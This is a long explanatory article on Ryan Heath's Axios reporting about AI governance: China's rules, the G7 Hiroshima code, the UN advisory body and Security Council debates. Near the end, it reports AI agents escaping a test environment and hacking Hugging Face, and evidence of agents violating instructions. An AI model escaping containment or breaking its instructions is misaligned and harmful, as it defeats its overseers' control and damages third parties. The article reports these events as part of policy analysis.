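# Ryan Heath's reporting on international AI governance, 2023–2024: the G7 Hiroshima process, the UN advisory body and US–China rule-making

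## Ryan Heath at Axios and his May 2023 report on China's AI rules

Ryan Heath is an Australian journalist who covered global technology for Axios, an American news site, from 2023 until May 2024. During that time, governments made their first serious attempts to agree on international rules for AI. The Group of Seven (G7) published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the UN Secretary-General appointed an advisory body, and the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI that the United States had proposed and China had co-sponsored. Before any of that, on 8 May 2023, Heath reported on China's existing domestic AI rules. China was ahead of the United States in regulating AI but had no seat in most of the forums where Western governments discussed it.

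Heath knew tech policy from working in government. Chris Roush reported in *Axios hires Heath to cover global technology* that Heath spent seven years as a speechwriter in the British civil service, then joined the European Commission, the EU's executive, in 2011, where he worked for its president, José Manuel Barroso, and for Vice President Neelie Kroes. He was speechwriter to the president and spokesman on technology. Between 2015 and 2023 he wrote newsletters for Politico, including Brussels Playbook, according to his Axios author page, *Ryan Heath*.

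Heath left Axios in May 2024 for Robin AI, a legal technology company. In the 10 May edition of Axios' AI+ newsletter, he told readers that he had "caught the AI bug" and was going to work at an AI startup, and his author page lists nothing after that edition. Roush's *Heath of Axios departs for legal tech company Robin AI* gives his new job as head of communications, while a profile by the public relations firm Weber Shandwick, *Ryan Heath*, describes him as leading Robin AI's expansion into the US. Heath now sits on the council of senior advisers of Weber Shandwick's advisory arm.

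### Who wrote what, and how to read it

Axios' Login newsletter of 8 May 2023 credits Heath by name with the China report, and the Benton Institute's index page, *Ryan Heath*, lists his December 2023 report on an American push at the UN. Axios' AI+ newsletter of 22 March 2024 credits him with the March 2024 scoop about China's support for the UN resolution, using the words "Ryan reports". The evidence that he wrote a September 2023 report on deadlock at the UN is only circumstantial. He mentioned in Axios' AI+ newsletter of 19 September 2023 that he was in New York for the General Assembly that week. Axios' edition of 22 September 2023 then credited him with a piece based on an interview with Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and the deadlock report also quotes Aguirre. Heath probably wrote the deadlock report, but it is safer to describe it as "an Axios report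 from his beat".

Axios published a book about its house style, which it called "Smart Brevity" (Axios, 2022). A story consists of short points, most of which open with a label such as "Why it matters", "Yes, but", "Be smart" or "The bottom line". Login, the technology newsletter that became AI+ in July 2023, used the same format.

The labels show each point's role in the story but not whose view it is, so anyone quoting Heath carelessly could easily credit him with other people's views. In the China report, the point under "Driving the news" is a fact: a public consultation on China's draft rules for generative AI was to close that Wednesday. The point under "Why it matters" is a judgment that the Biden administration was behind both allies and adversaries. Heath cites nobody for it, so it is his own or Axios's. The point under "Yes, but" comes from unnamed tech industry insiders, and the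 forecast under "What's next" comes from Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

The newsletter version was also shorter than the website version. It left out Toner's forecast and "The bottom line", so people who read the story only by email got a rosier account of China's rules.

### The international bodies

The G7 is one of four organisations that recur in the coverage. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, and the EU also takes part. Its leaders make joint commitments that nobody can enforce.

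Axios' *Don't hold your breath for global AI rules* (2023) calls the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) "an economic think tank for governments". Most of its members are rich democracies. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) counts 36 members in 2019, and neither China nor Russia was one. The OECD published voluntary principles for trustworthy AI that year.

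The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, writes treaties that bind the states that ratify them. Its convention on AI dates from 5 September 2024, after Heath had left journalism. States outside Europe can take part, and CSIS, in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), counted the treaty among the steps by which the Biden administration embraced international institutions.

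All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, but its resolutions have no legal force. Security Council resolutions are binding, but China, Russia and the US can each veto them. Axios observed in *UN deadlocked over regulating AI* (2023) that the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe all exclude China by default. Of these four bodies, the UN is the only one where China has a right to take part.

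### China's rules as they stood in May 2023

Heath's Axios article *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023) starts its chronology in 2017 with the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. He wrote that Chinese authorities had since built up six years of regulatory know-how, which is a generous estimate. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace whom Heath interviewed, explained two months later in a detailed study, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), that the 2017 plan was mainly about promoting the industry, though it did include a timetable for regulation up to 2030. The first major binding rules on algorithms came only at the end of 2021. When officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that leads on AI, first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they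 reportedly showed little grasp of the technical details.

Those first rules dealt with recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees in a feed. Sheehan traced them to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, whose automated feeds threatened the party's hold on public debate. The drafters later added other concerns, such as the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for delivery workers. The rules gave users the right to switch recommendations off and to get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Developers had to file details of their training data and methods with a new government registry and assess their own security. The CAC reused the registry in each later regulation.

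The next rules, dated 25 November 2022, covered "deep synthesis", a term the technology company Tencent had promoted as a blander alternative to "deepfakes". They required conspicuous labels on synthetic content that might mislead the public, and real-name registration for the people who make it. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Heath noted that the regulators had not foreseen the breakthrough in text but had given themselves a head start on regulating it. Sheehan's account supports this: the 2022 rules technically covered most generative AI, but officials found them inadequate for chatbots and quickly wrote a new draft.

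That draft, from 11 April 2023, prompted Heath's story. It would require providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and the truth and accuracy of their models' output. Sheehan thought this potentially impossible for a language model, which learns from text scraped from millions of websites and sometimes produces made-up facts.

Heath also listed a national privacy law and a code of ethics for AI, and described the code as setting requirements for new products. Sheehan classed the code as high-level guidance from an expert committee and left the privacy law out of his study because it is not primarily about AI. Heath's list makes China's AI rules look somewhat more extensive and binding than they were. He also wrote that Brussels was already "delivering rights", which was premature because the EU's AI Act was still pending that summer. In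 September, Axios described the act as close to final.

### What Heath thought China was after

Heath gave three domestic reasons for Beijing's speed in regulating AI: to tighten central control of public debate, to build up companies enmeshed with the Communist Party, and to raise trust in AI, which brings in consumers and so spurs growth. For the third, he quoted Toner, who said that a lively AI industry needs consumers who trust its products. He cited no source for the other two.

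Sheehan's list of goals only partly overlaps with Heath's. Both put information control first and included a wish to lead the world in AI development. Sheehan did not list party-linked companies among the main goals, but he did include an effort to deal with the social and economic harms of AI, which Heath touched on only in passing. Sheehan argued that the scholars, journalists and officials who shaped the rules were grappling with much the same problems as their counterparts abroad, within much tighter political limits.

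Heath's boldest claim in the article was that if China regulates first, it can project its standards globally and shape "lucrative and pliable markets". He ended by saying that Beijing was laying a foundation for AI exports across the Global South (developing countries). He cited no one for this and named no country that had adopted a Chinese rule. The idea was circulating in Washington, where Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was warning that the US could not let its adversary "write the rules of the road".

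Heath's claim is weak as an account of China's motives. Sheehan concluded, on good evidence from the regulations and from conversations with Chinese policy people, that leadership in AI governance was a "nice-to-have" for Beijing. A government that wanted to set the world's AI rules would hardly have begun with recommendation algorithms, which barely featured in the international debate, or issued a regulation on them that never uses the term "artificial intelligence". Chinese analysts had even hoped the EU would regulate first so that they could learn from it. Heath's claim is stronger as a prediction about the rules' effects, because Sheehan also expected them to spread abroad as default settings in exported products, such as the content controls on language models in Indonesia.

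### Three experts and their doubts

Heath included a good deal of contrary opinion. Sheehan told him that fear of AI's downsides had driven the first rules, and that this kind of regulation is iterative, with very little chance of getting it right the first time. A Chinese job applicant might in principle challenge a rejection by a hiring algorithm, but Russell Wald, policy director at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, saw little chance of people using such new rights at scale. His doubt is in tension with Heath's opening verdict that Beijing was "actually delivering rights". Heath added that very few people in the West expected the rules to restrain the Chinese state. Sheehan did not dispute that the party can disregard its own rules, but he thought it a mistake to dismiss them for that reason, since they change what companies build.

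Toner expected the rules to push Chinese companies towards narrow business applications, which are easier to keep within tight limits, and to leave China struggling to "push the frontier of the field forward".

China soon softened the regulation she had in mind. It published the final version in July 2023, and Sheehan added a note to his paper calling it "significantly less restrictive" than the draft. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, requires providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of their training data, whereas the draft would have required them to guarantee it. It also exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

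Companies still faced a heavy burden. Before releasing a public model, they must register it and test it with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be "correct", according to Sheehan (2026) in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. Some companies waited months for approval. Others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses, roughly as the first half of Toner's forecast had suggested.

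The second half looked sound for about a year and a half. China's best models were already far behind when the regulation took effect, and in July 2024, after Heath had left, Axios reported in *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) that the CAC's demands were slowing progress. Then the gap narrowed. Early in 2025, investors' alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek took hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology stocks. By June 2026, Sheehan wrote that China had "largely caught up" while subject to the world's most burdensome AI regulations. He added that over the previous year American companies had regained some of their advantage, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as the example.

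Taken literally, Toner was right, because American companies still lead and Chinese ones follow. But "struggle" is a strong word for companies that largely caught up within three years, and regulation is probably not the main reason they still trail. Sheehan attributes the American edge to capital and computing power, which favor American companies whatever rules either government makes. He doesn't think regulation caused China's catch-up either. No one knows how much faster Chinese companies would have moved without the CAC, but the insiders who told Heath in 2023 that China's rules were an American advantage seem to have overrated the rules' effect.

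## The G7 Hiroshima process and the exclusion of China, 2023 to 2026

Later in May 2023, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and directed their ministers to draw up an international framework for advanced AI. China, which does not belong to the G7, took no part. The main result was a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which the leaders published on 30 October 2023. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own accounts of how they follow it. Dozens of other countries have since declared their support, while China has promoted its own organisation.

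### From the summit to the policy framework

The G7's digital ministers met by video for one hour on 7 September, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023). They focused on generative AI and on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They also welcomed an OECD report meant to give members a common understanding of generative AI.

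In their 30 October statement, the G7 leaders (2023) called on developers to commit to the new code. They told the ministers to finish a broader policy package by the end of the year and to consult governments outside the G7, including those of developing countries.

The ministers endorsed the package on 1 December. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, divides the package into four parts: the OECD's report, joint projects on matters such as labelling AI-generated content, twelve principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, and the code, which expands eleven of those principles into instructions for developers. The code omits the principle on responsible use.

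Heath does not appear to have written an article about the Hiroshima process. His colleague Ina Fried wrote the Axios AI+ newsletter of 30 October, which led with President Biden's executive order on AI and gave the G7 code one line, crediting Reuters. A week later, an Axios (2023) report on the same burst of diplomacy gave the code one sentence. Ashley Gold probably wrote that report, since one of the people it quotes "told Ashley" his opinion.

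Heath came closest to the subject in Axios' *Scoop* (2023), his December report on an American push at the UN. He wrote that the richest and most powerful governments behind international AI initiatives had until then steered away from the UN. He cited no source for this, so it is his own judgment or Axios's, but the description fits the Hiroshima process well.

### The code's eleven actions

The first action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is the longest and concerns testing. Developers should test a system throughout its life, and especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The G7 listed the risks that deserve attention:

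- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- threats to health and safety, for instance through control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of the law
- disinformation and other threats to democratic values and human rights
- a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community"

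Under the second action, developers should continue this work after release by watching for misuse and new weaknesses. The G7 also encouraged them to offer rewards to outsiders who report flaws.

Three actions deal with reporting. Developers should publish a report on every significant new release, covering its limitations, the evaluations they ran and the results of red-teaming. They should share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with one another, with governments and with researchers. They should also disclose their policies for managing risk.

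The G7 asked developers to protect model weights from insiders as well as hackers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief would need them to run a copy. The G7 also asked developers to use watermarks or similar techniques, where feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated material. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user.

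Two actions set priorities for research and development, one for work on safety and reducing risks and the other for AI that addresses problems in areas such as climate change, health and education. The last two ask developers to support international technical standards and to take care with data, including the quality of training data, personal information and copyright.

The G7 never defined "advanced AI systems" beyond saying that they include "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". Biden's executive order, published the same day, was more exact. It applied to future models above a specified level of computing power that posed serious risks, and required their developers to notify the government and share safety test results. CSIS thought the G7's open wording was probably a way to keep up with changing technology, but it left companies unsure whether they were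 covered. Dana Rao, an executive at the software company Adobe, complained to Axios that week about vague criteria in AI law generally, saying that a company that cannot tell whether a law covers it is "stuck at the starting gate".

Much else in the code depends on the developer's judgment. Testing should ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", and developers should attend to the listed risks "as appropriate". They should not release systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the G7 did not say how to measure "substantial" or which test results should stop a release. Developers face no penalty for ignoring the code, and each government may apply it in its own way. In 2023 the G7 only promised to develop monitoring tools.

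CSIS made a reasonable case that a voluntary code can still have effects. Companies can refer to it in contracts, courts can consider it when deciding who is liable for harm, and governments can copy it into law. Japan had already included the principles in its AI guidelines for business. But CSIS also concluded that the code "lacks specificity to serve as useful material guidance". That criticism is hard to dispute, because a developer could read all eleven actions and still not know whether it complied.

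The vagueness probably helped the G7 agree so quickly. The EU was finishing a binding AI law while the US, Japan and the UK preferred lighter regulation, and the text had to be acceptable to all of them. CSIS found that the code overlapped heavily with what the members were already doing. It was also similar to what some companies had already agreed to do. Inflection AI said in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that it had signed similar voluntary commitments at the White House in July.

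### What companies tell the OECD

The promised monitoring took another fifteen months to begin. In *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (March 2024), the G7 ministers called for tools to track how companies apply the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries and opened the full system on 7 February 2025. Its questions follow the code's eleven actions, and the OECD publishes the answers.

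Seventeen organisations published the first reports in April 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as seven Japanese companies and a preparatory school. By 4 May 2026 the total had reached 25.

An outsider can compare such a report with others and try to check its claims. Suppose a developer tells the OECD that its own staff and outside experts test its models before release for biological weapons risks, which are on the first action's list. Anyone can read that answer and compare it with a competitor's answer to the same question. A reader can also look for the evaluation details that the developer should be publishing with each major release, and can contact the outside experts if the developer names them.

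Beyond that, the reader has to trust the company. The G7 wants the tests to take place in secure environments, but it set no standard for how demanding they should be. A company that ran a weak test and one that ran a demanding test could both truthfully give the OECD the same answer. The reports are therefore useful for finding out which practices companies will publicly endorse, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular model is safe.

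CAIDP is one of the organisations that support the process. It welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability, but in June 2025 it told the G7 leaders that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" and asked for enforceable rules.

The OECD has tried to widen participation instead. On 28 May 2026 it launched a simpler version of the questionnaire, designed partly for small companies, with different questions for organisations that build models, those that build applications and those that only use AI. The OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. The new version addressed two suggestions CSIS made in 2024: a standard format for companies' reports, and attention to businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it.

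A longer list is not necessarily better, though. The G7 wrote the code of conduct for the most advanced systems, which only a few companies build. Those that pledged included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, but also RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Anthropic and Google, which had reported in 2025, were missing from the new list, although they could still submit later. Meta had helped the OECD develop the reporting system, as *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* shows, but it was neither in the first group of seventeen nor among those that pledged in 2026.

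### The summits of 2025 and 2026

At Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, the G7 leaders shifted their attention to AI adoption and launched a plan to help small and medium-sized companies use AI. They said in their statement that the Hiroshima process could raise confidence in AI among businesses and consumers. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) noted that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the discussions. In December the G7 ministers asked the OECD to make companies' reports easier to understand.

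In May 2026 the ministers welcomed the revised questionnaire. Less than three weeks later, at the summit in Évian, France, the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. None of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae raised the Hiroshima process at a working lunch on 17 June 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). Executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and several smaller AI companies attended. The main news from the lunch was that President Trump and his officials discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, as Axios reported in *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*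 (2026). Two weeks later, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) returned to the old complaint about voluntary rules.

The Hiroshima process continues, mainly as a reporting exercise that the OECD runs and Japan champions. The leaders who started it no longer treat it as the obvious place to agree on rules for the most powerful models.

### Does it matter that China was absent?

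In September 2023, while the G7 was still drafting the code, an Axios report from Heath's beat called China's involvement "the thorniest question in AI governance", apart from deciding what guardrails powerful models need. The difficulty was that most of the forums working on AI rules excluded China by default. This was true of at least the G7, because Western governments took AI to groups they already belonged to, and China had never been a member.

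Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that many AI governance efforts were "non-starters" because they would lack support from developing countries or China. A code that covers American, European and Japanese companies gives them no assurance that their Chinese competitors will follow the same rules. Governments that have no say in drafting a code also have less reason to adopt it.

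The usual reply is that like-minded states can agree faster and let others adopt the finished text later. CSIS made this argument for the G7, saying that its members share democratic values and are home to most of the companies that develop advanced AI, so common rules among them would already cover much of the industry.

The claim about speed is weaker than it looks, because governments could evidently also reach a quick agreement that included China, provided that it stayed general. The G7 produced the code in about five months, which is quick for seven governments and the EU. But in the same week that the G7 published it, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a joint declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China, which the UK had invited, was one of the 28.

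The smaller group gained a more detailed text, addressed directly to companies and based on values that Beijing would have resisted. Under the code, developers should not build systems that "undermine democratic values". China would have been unlikely to sign that while its own regulator was testing chatbots for politically correct answers.

The G7 did better at letting others join later. On 2 May 2024 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, for governments that support the code and the principles. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. By March 2026 it had 66, and since the OECD has about 40 members, at least two dozen of the 66 must come from outside it. Al Olama's warning about developing countries was too pessimistic if the test is whether governments are willing to join. But membership is voluntary and doesn't require a government to regulate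 anyone, so joining commits it to almost nothing. The size of the group is a sign of goodwill towards the G7's approach, but a poor measure of whether that approach has changed what any company does.

No major Chinese AI developer was among the first companies to report to the OECD or on the list of pledges for 2026. France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to the Évian summit, but not China. China has been recruiting members for its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai a year later, as Tanner and colleagues reported.

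## The UN deadlock of September 2023 and the Secretary-General's advisory body

The UN was the obvious forum for AI rules that would cover China and developing countries as well as the G7. On 21 September 2023, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, an Axios report on Heath's beat gave the UN almost no chance of producing such rules. Five weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed 39 experts to suggest how governments could manage AI together. Governments have since adopted two of the experts' seven proposals by setting up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, neither of which can make binding rules.

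### What Axios reported in September 2023

Axios warned that readers who thought the US Congress was slow on AI would wait much longer for a global regulator or treaty. It said political gridlock at the UN since Russia's invasion of Ukraine "virtually eliminates the prospect for action". Axios cited no source for this claim, so it is the outlet's own conclusion.

Part of the evidence was that President Biden was the only leader of the Security Council's five permanent members who came. But a split over the war in Ukraine can't explain the absence of the British and French leaders, whose countries were American allies backing Ukraine.

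Guterres called that week for "some global entity" that could monitor and regulate AI, and warned that governments alone could not control it. But he admitted in a CNN interview that the UN "has no power at all" to bring the superpowers together.

He had been more specific in July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In the *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science. A body like the IAEA might inspect AI companies, while one like the IPCC could only publish what scientists know. Governments could therefore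 support "some global entity" without agreeing on its powers.

Axios also reported that a plurality of the AI experts it had surveyed, possibly less than half, supported global guardrails, but the article gave no percentages. In his December report on the American push at the UN, Heath wrote more confidently that global governance of powerful AI was popular with both experts and the public.

The three people Axios quoted at greatest length were more hopeful than the headline. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the Emirati minister who thought many efforts were non-starters, wanted governments to agree on common principles first and then apply them at home. Aisén Etcheverry, Chile's technology minister, wanted to discuss both regulation and how to build countries' capacity to use AI. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute had led a call that spring to pause AI development, was optimistic that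 leaders were taking the possibility of runaway AI seriously. None of them mentioned Ukraine in the passages Axios quoted.

Under its "Yes, but" label, Axios added that effective guardrails don't depend on a new global agency or treaty, and pointed to the EU's nearly finished AI law. This is a fair point and somewhat weakens the story, because deadlock at the UN matters less if national and regional laws can provide many of the guardrails.

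The report's forecast about a regulator or treaty has been right so far, since the UN has produced neither in more than three years. But Axios's broader claim about the prospect for action was too pessimistic. Within two years, the General Assembly had adopted the US-led resolution on AI and created the scientific panel.

### The 39 members

Axios ended its September report with Guterres's plan for an advisory board. He had first proposed one in 2020. The High-level Advisory Body on AI began work on 26 October 2023 for a 12-month term. Under its terms of reference, it was to write two reports. The first would analyse the options for international governance, and the second could make detailed recommendations for "a new international agency". But Guterres told the members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives".

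Guterres chose the members from more than 2,000 nominations submitted by governments and through a public call. The members came from 33 countries, and he said that half were from the global North and half from the South. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, who had been in charge of AI policy in the Spanish government, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Other members from industry included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Al Olama and two Chinese academics, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, also joined.

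The members of the UN AI Advisory Body all served in a personal capacity, so the body could not commit their governments or employers to anything. Although some members came from industry, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the body's interim report, said that self-regulation was not enough and called for "binding norms enforced by member states". The report represented a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

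In December 2023, Heath gave the number of members as 37, but 39 is the better figure. The UN gives it on its page about the body, and the interim report lists 39 names. An early UN page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, described a body of "up to 32 experts", but it predates Guterres's choice of members. The terms of reference provide for 38 members and a "member Secretary", evidently Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who is on the list and whose office housed the secretariat. Leaving him out gives 38. Heath may have reached 37 by leaving out the two co-chairs, but that is a guess.

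### The interim report and the missing agency

The interim report came out on 21 December 2023, less than two months after the body began work. It set out five principles. AI governance should:

- include everyone, especially people in developing countries
- serve the public interest
- develop together with rules on data
- be universal and link existing institutions with new ones
- rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the UN's development goals

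It also listed seven functions that international institutions should perform, roughly in order of how much authority each would need:

1. regular scientific assessment of where AI is heading
2. making different countries' rules compatible, through a framework endorsed at the UN
3. common standards for safety and risk management
4. support for developing and using AI, especially in poorer countries
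5. sharing talent, data and computing power
6. monitoring risks, reporting incidents and responding to emergencies
7. holding states and companies to agreed norms, possibly binding ones

The members thought the UN could organise scientific assessment within six to twelve months. They expected enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity, which might include "off-switches", to take more than three years.

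The group did not say which institution should do any of this. At a meeting with journalists in Davos in January 2024, which the UN transcribed, Manyika said the group had wanted to agree on functions before choosing a form. Most members thought they couldn't "copy and paste" an existing agency. Some had wanted to "put a marker down" because they feared nobody would otherwise care about the report. Marietje Schaake, a member from Stanford University, replied that after six weeks of meetings it would be inappropriate to claim to know how to govern AI globally.

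Guterres agreed with the cautious side. He said the UN was "not asking to be the leaders" of a global system and that no existing organisation was an exact model. This was a retreat from July, but he had already given good reasons for it then. Private companies lead the development of AI tools, which, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world with very little trace. This makes copies of a model much harder for inspectors to find than uranium at a known site.

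The advisory body's members made a case for global governance, but they were cautious and left most of the question of the UN's role for the following year. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* asked whether the UN should create institutions, rely on those it had, offer governments models to follow or just be "a kind of global scold".

### Washington's objections

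On 25 March 2024 the members briefed governments on more concrete ideas. They proposed a scientific panel that would report every six months, an annual high-level meeting, a technical forum on standards outside the UN, a partnership to build capacity in developing countries, and a global fund with $10 billion to start. They also wanted a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They conceded that an agency modelled on the IAEA would be premature.

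The US government thought all of it was premature. In April, the international development news site Devex reported on a confidential paper that US diplomats had given to other governments. According to Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, the Americans argued that nobody had yet shown what existing UN agencies could not do. They suggested, for example, that the Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI and food security, and that the World Meteorological Organization could study AI and weather forecasts. They said that a new forum for debate might duplicate two the UN already had, and that a scientific panel might struggle to reach consensus on technical matters, which could make it counterproductive. They also warned other governments not to read the US-led resolution of March as a call for new UN agencies.

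Lynch described a turf war between Gill and UN agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which thought they were already doing what he proposed.

Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worried about centralisation in the draft Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology that took up some of the advisory body's ideas. He thought the effort to rethink the system was worthwhile, but saw an attempt to concentrate functions in the Secretary-General's office. In his view, experience with the internet favoured decentralised governance.

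In September 2023, Axios blamed great-power conflict over Ukraine for the UN's weakness on AI. The American paper complicates that explanation. The best-documented resistance to new UN institutions in 2024 came from the Biden administration, which was promoting its own AI resolution at the UN and whose arguments had nothing to do with the war. But the paper is probably not why the experts avoided proposing an agency, because they had already conceded that point in the presentation the Americans were responding to.

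The objection about duplication was reasonable, because several UN agencies were already working on AI. But the advisory body pointed out in its final report that none of them covered the whole subject. An expert on crops or weather is also not well placed to judge whether a general-purpose model is safe.

### The final report's seven recommendations

The body published its final report on 19 September 2024, four months after Heath had left Axios. The members had consulted widely, with more than 500 experts taking part in 18 sessions on particular topics. In the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they kept most of the ideas that Washington had called premature:

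| Recommendation | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Annual reports on AI's capabilities and risks, with extra ones when new risks emerge |
| Policy dialogue | Meetings twice a year for governments, companies and others |
| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and technical standards, and a search for gaps |
| Capacity development network | Training, computing power and data through linked centres |
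| Global fund | Money and donated resources for countries that lack them |
| Global data framework | Common principles for the data that developers use in training |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support for the other six and advice to the Secretary-General |

The members' strongest argument for using the UN was that most countries had no part in the alternatives. They looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD, and found that only the seven G7 countries belonged to all of them. Another 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none.

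The members still did not ask for an agency. They preferred a light network, citing the difficulty of building large international institutions, but said that if the risks became more acute, governments might need a body that could verify compliance and enforce rules. They recalled that the world wars had led to the modern international system and that ever more powerful weapons had led to limits on their spread. Axios had made a similar point in 2023, writing that the UN had acted on emerging risks only after catastrophes. If both are right, governments that wait for the risks to become acute might not act until after a disaster.

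### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the scientific panel in 2025, as Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) recounts. It has 40 experts, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Its preliminary report appeared in July 2026. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the panel found that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. It also found that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is growing.

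American officials doubted in 2024 that such a panel could agree, but that objection now looks overstated because the panel published a substantial assessment within about a year of its creation. The panel can also respond to events, as it did in September 2026 when it described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But it can only assess evidence and publish the results. It cannot force a company to open its systems to inspection or a government to act on its findings.

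The panel's findings went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All UN members, including the 118 that the advisory body had found belonged to no other initiative, can compare policies there, but the Dialogue cannot pass laws or punish anyone.

The other recommendations are harder to trace to a result. In August 2025, Guterres gave governments a report on voluntary ways to finance AI in developing countries, which falls short of the fund the experts recommended. Gill is now special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, and his office does part of the work the experts wanted an AI office to do.

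### The Security Council takes up loss of control

The Security Council, whose resolutions are binding, discussed the dangers of advanced AI on 23 September 2026. It had held formal meetings on AI before, but this was the first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency that month, invited Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

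Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in the incident at the company. Bengio told the ambassadors that such agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human".

The speakers' proposals resembled the more demanding functions in the interim report. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what advanced models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

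Turning any of this into a binding resolution would be difficult. The meeting was a briefing, where members hear speakers and make statements. The permanent members, any of whom can veto a resolution, also disagreed. The French foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together at the UN. According to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Russia's representative said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against any drift "toward global governance".

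In November 2026, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. His term ends on 31 December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

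## The US resolution at the UN and China's support, December 2023 to March 2024 and after

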